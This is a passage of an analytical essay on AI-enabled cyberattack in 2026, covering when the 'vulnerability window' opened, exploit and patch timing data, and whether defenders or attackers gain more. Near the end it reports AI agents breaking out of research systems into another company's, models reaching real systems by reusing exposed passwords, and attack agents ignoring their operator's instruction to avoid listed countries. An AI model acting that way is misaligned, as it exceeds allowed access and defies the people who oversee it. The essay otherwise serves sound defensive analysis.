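A language model also does more of an attacker's work than a fuzzer, which finds a crash that a skilled person then has to turn into an exploit. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The same skills help defenders write patches, so this difference doesn't refute the forecast. But the forecast has the same weakness as Fuller's claim about weapons and counters, because "eventually" is compatible with a window of any length.

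*The Defender's Window*, a post by OpenAI's president, Brockman, gives the clearest reasoning behind the defenders' window. His company at first released its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only a few months behind. Until those catch up, defenders can use AI to fix flaws that have built up for years. Later, he expects, AI will write much more secure code and prove mathematically that programs are safe, which may favor defenders permanently.

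A defenders' window is a head start, so its end is bad for the defender, unlike the end of a vulnerability window. If defenders need 12 months to fix their systems and attackers get comparable models after 4, the defenders are exposed for 8 months. They avoid a vulnerability window only if they finish the work before the head start ends. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warns that defending the world's software might take years, while AI is likely to advance substantially within months. If both companies are right, the head start is too short to prevent a vulnerability window. Their advice to hurry still holds, because each month saved on the work shortens the exposure.

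Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on a mechanism: a cure takes far longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread, and many viruses still have no cure. Their one historical case, the attempt to build a shield against nuclear missiles, adds little. The attempt failed to produce an impermeable defense. That standard is reasonable for nuclear weapons but not for every disease, since vaccines, masks and quarantine can be useful even when they give only partial protection.

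Natural epidemics would have been a better reference class, and they partly support the argument, because both Covid-19 and HIV spread around the world before a good medical defense was ready. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized a vaccine that December. That was very fast, but about 1.5 million people had already died by the official counts. Drug combinations that reliably suppressed HIV came 13 years after the virus was discovered in 1983. However, neither virus was a weapon, and neither case shows what AI would do for vaccine developers.

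The optimists' argument uses the most data. Since the 1970s, computing has become about ten million times cheaper, yet viruses and ransomware have not overrun the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the population killed in war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. One possible reason is that attackers also have to defend themselves, so a technology that makes attacking easier threatens everyone who uses it. The optimists conclude that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to be different.

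These trends are poor measures of the offense-defense balance. The First World War killed millions when the defense was strong. The internet's record is also partly circular evidence, because companies would not have moved so much business online if they had been unable to protect it.

Long trends can also hide vulnerability windows. Suppose war kills 10 people per 100,000 each year for 48 years, and 100 per 100,000 each year during a two-year window. The 50-year average is 13.6, which would hardly stand out in a series that has often swung between about 1 and 100. The later return to normal does not help a society that is conquered in those two years. Critics of the optimists have made this point about AI and added that an AI might not need to defend itself against weapons that only harm living things. The trends give some reason to doubt that AI will favor attackers permanently, but they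 are compatible with every window length discussed so far.

### When the AI window opened

AI-enabled cyberattack has at least four plausible breakthrough dates in 2026.

| Possible start | Date | Equivalent for an older weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | April 7 | Prototype |
| AI agents attack print servers in 48 countries | August 31 | First major use |
| AI-assisted attacks rise markedly in Britain | September | Wide use |
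| British officials announce a "major step change" | December | Improved model |

The capability existed by the spring. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a newer version of Mythos Preview attack two simulated networks. It completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second exercise, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. But Anthropic had given the model only to selected defenders. A window opens only when an attacker has a working weapon, so April is probably too early a start date.

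*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how, by the end of August, one person had directed a few hundred AI agents at a type of print-management server common in schools and offices. The agents, which ran on a cheap open-weight model, wrote exploits for two vulnerabilities that had been public for four days. They broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting. Ezra and Zhang were writing for a venture capital firm's newsletter, but their victim count comes from the security company GreyNoise, which counted 395 compromised organizations, half of them schools.

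*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on November 24, dates the wider change to September. Three weeks before the post, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements measure slightly different things, but a historian trying to date the window in early November might well have concluded that it had not opened.

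NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* followed in December. If every large improvement starts a new vulnerability window, AI will produce several a year, as drones have in Ukraine.

Whether this is a new means of attack is also debatable. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the November post, attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and their tools gave them no ability that typical attackers lacked. The attacks were just faster, cheaper and more persistent. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 saw AI in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter, though the real share may be higher because victims can't always tell whether attackers used AI. The window opened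 decades ago if the weapon is hacking in general, but August 31 is the latest sensible start if the weapon is hacking by AI agents at a scale that human attackers could not afford.

### Time to exploit and time to patch

Researchers often cite the shrinking time to exploit as evidence of AI's effect. Google's analysts measure it from the release of a patch. Help Net Security reports that their average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative number means exploitation began before the patch came out.

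Most of that fall can't be due to recent AI, since 64 days of the 70-day drop had occurred by 2024. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The average is also easy to misread, because it can be negative even when attackers exploit most vulnerabilities after the patch. If they exploit one vulnerability 30 days before its patch and two others 2 and 7 days after theirs, the mean is minus 7 days.

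Rapid7 instead measures the time from a vulnerability's publication to its listing in a US government catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that in 2025 the median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. The mean is still almost six times the median because a few vulnerabilities take much longer than the rest to reach the catalog.

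For the third quarter of 2026, Pogorelec (2026) reports that 71% of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure, and Townsend reports an average of three days for severe flaws. These intervals start and end at different events, so they should not be combined into a single trend.

All these figures leave out vulnerabilities that attackers never exploited, so they select cases by their outcome. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by late July 2026, attackers had exploited only 1 percent of the vulnerabilities that AI had discovered. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck concluded that AI was so far helping people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them. The 1 percent figure could rise as attackers get to the remaining vulnerabilities.

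The latest large study, Verizon's survey of more than 13,000 organizations, found slower patching of vulnerabilities in the same government catalog. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the median time to fully patch a vulnerability rose from 32 days to 43, and that the share fully patched fell from 38 percent to 26 percent. The study's breach data end in October 2025, so these figures don't reflect Mythos Preview.

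Defenders may have been working as hard as before. The typical organization had 16 of these vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11 a year earlier. Thirty-eight percent of 11 and 26 percent of 16 are both about 4.2, which suggests that organizations fixed about the same number each year. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an overall share.

The 43-day figure presumably leaves out the roughly three-quarters of vulnerabilities that are still open, so it understates the typical wait. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, accounts for these with a survival curve based on more than a billion records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. A newer estimate by the ratings company Moody's puts the median at 87 days, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. That is about twice Verizon's figure,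 but the two companies probably studied different organizations, so it doesn't show that patching times doubled in a year.

Each unpatched vulnerability has its own short window. The danger to an organization depends on how many are open at once, which on average is the number that arrive each day times the days each stays open. If 16 arrive each year and stay open for an average of 43 days, about 1.9 are open at any time. If AI raised the number to 160 a year and cut the average patching time to 10 days, about 4.4 would be open, so the organization would be more exposed despite patching more than four times as fast.

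### Whether it has closed

| Window ends when | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Defenders can find the flaws | Reached by April for much important software |
| Software makers issue patches | Under way at record rates |
| Users install the patches | Weeks or months behind, and years behind in some infrastructure |
| Losses fall | No sign of it yet |

In April, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, because people had to check each report before passing it on. The pace has since increased. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, noted in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn.

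By the strictest standard the window is still open, so a dataset should list it as right-censored, with a lag so far of about three months from August 31 or eight months from the April announcement. But the NCSC also found that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A counter therefore exists, and many exposed people don't have it, much as many cities had no bastions long after engineers knew how to build them.

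### What could break the comparison

AI can speed up both attackers and defenders, but not necessarily by the same amount. An attacker knows at once whether an exploit worked, which suits automation. A defender often has no such signal, and a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon of the NCSC argued for this reason that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

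Suppose an attacker needs 20 days of technical work to write an exploit, while a defender needs 10 days of technical work and 30 days of testing and approval to patch the flaw. The defender is exposed for 20 days. If the same AI makes technical work ten times faster for both sides, the attacker needs 2 days and the defender needs 31, so the exposure grows to 29 days.

The NCSC nevertheless expects defenders to keep a structural advantage. Defenders own the systems, so they can monitor and change them and decide what counts as normal behavior. Chismon was writing about the near future, so both views could be right.

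Few defenders in the historical cases had the enemy's weapon before the enemy did. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations. In October it opened its most capable models to qualifying security professionals through a program with three levels of access. The closest precedent for this early access is probably phosgene, which British chemists had prepared for before German troops used it against British forces. A head start could make the window very short for a large software company, but it does less for a school with an old print server. The head start may not last long, as RUSI, a British defense think tank, expects the capability to spread and points to similar work at OpenAI and at a Chinese security company.

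Software is also much easier to fix than a ring of fortresses. Once someone has written a patch, copying it costs almost nothing. When Brockman had an AI agent check his personal website, the agent found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour. But the site was simple, and as its only owner he could approve every change himself. Operators of power and water systems often can't shut the systems down to install a patch, and some of the software comes from companies that no longer exist. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast these systems with the Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates.

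Patching can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows them where the flaw was. AI makes that comparison easy, so releasing a patch sooner can leave users who are slow to install it worse off than before. Even a hint may be enough to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a vulnerability well before the patch, with only a rough idea of what it was about. In another case, attackers tried to exploit flaws in PHP, a language behind most websites, 12 hours before the fix was available.

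The adversary may itself be an AI, which is the hardest difference from past cases to allow for. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's research systems and into those of another AI company, Hugging Face, without a person directing each step. That summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. The agents in the August campaign ignored their operator's instruction to avoid 28 listed countries.

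Human attackers took about a generation to assimilate new weapons, and their wars usually ended. AI agents can apply a lesson from a failed attack immediately, and an AI that nobody controls might have no government to sign an armistice. But today's agents need computers that people own and can switch off. No case in the historical record involves a non-human adversary that makes plans, so there is no direct precedent for a conflict with an uncontrolled AI.

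### Why use the record anyway

A wide base rate can still correct an overconfident forecaster. The invented list of eight windows gave a prediction interval from 18 days to about 500 years, but a forecaster can still use it to estimate the chance that a window already open for three months will close within the next year.

| Windows in the sample | Chance of closing in the next year |
|---|---|
| All eight | 18% |
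| Four tactical fixes | 56% |
| Four infrastructure projects | 1% |

The calculation divides the share of predicted lags between 3 and 15 months by the share longer than 3 months. With all eight windows, the chance that the total lag will exceed five years is about 55 percent. The lags are invented, so these are not forecasts about AI. With a real list, someone who was sure that the window would close within months, or that it would stay open for decades, would have to explain why AI is unlike most of the cases. They might have a good explanation, because software is unusual and length bias would make a list of famous windows too pessimistic.

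The choice between the last two rows matters far more than any average. Old cases are probably most useful for making that choice, since they can suggest which mechanism to look for even when their dates don't apply to AI. Mustard gas shows that an attacker who can change the weapon may reopen a window that a good defense had nearly closed. The same could happen with AI whenever a much better model comes out.

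The reason fuzzers helped defenders is also more convincing evidence than the single fact that they did. Developers can run a fuzzer on their own code before they release it, while attackers usually have to wait until afterwards. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models, which defenders could use to fix bugs before new code ships. That advantage doesn't help with old software already running in a water plant. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree on this point, although the two groups' main forecasts differ. Both arguments imply that the window should close first for new software with frequent updates, and last for infrastructure that its owners can't easily patch.
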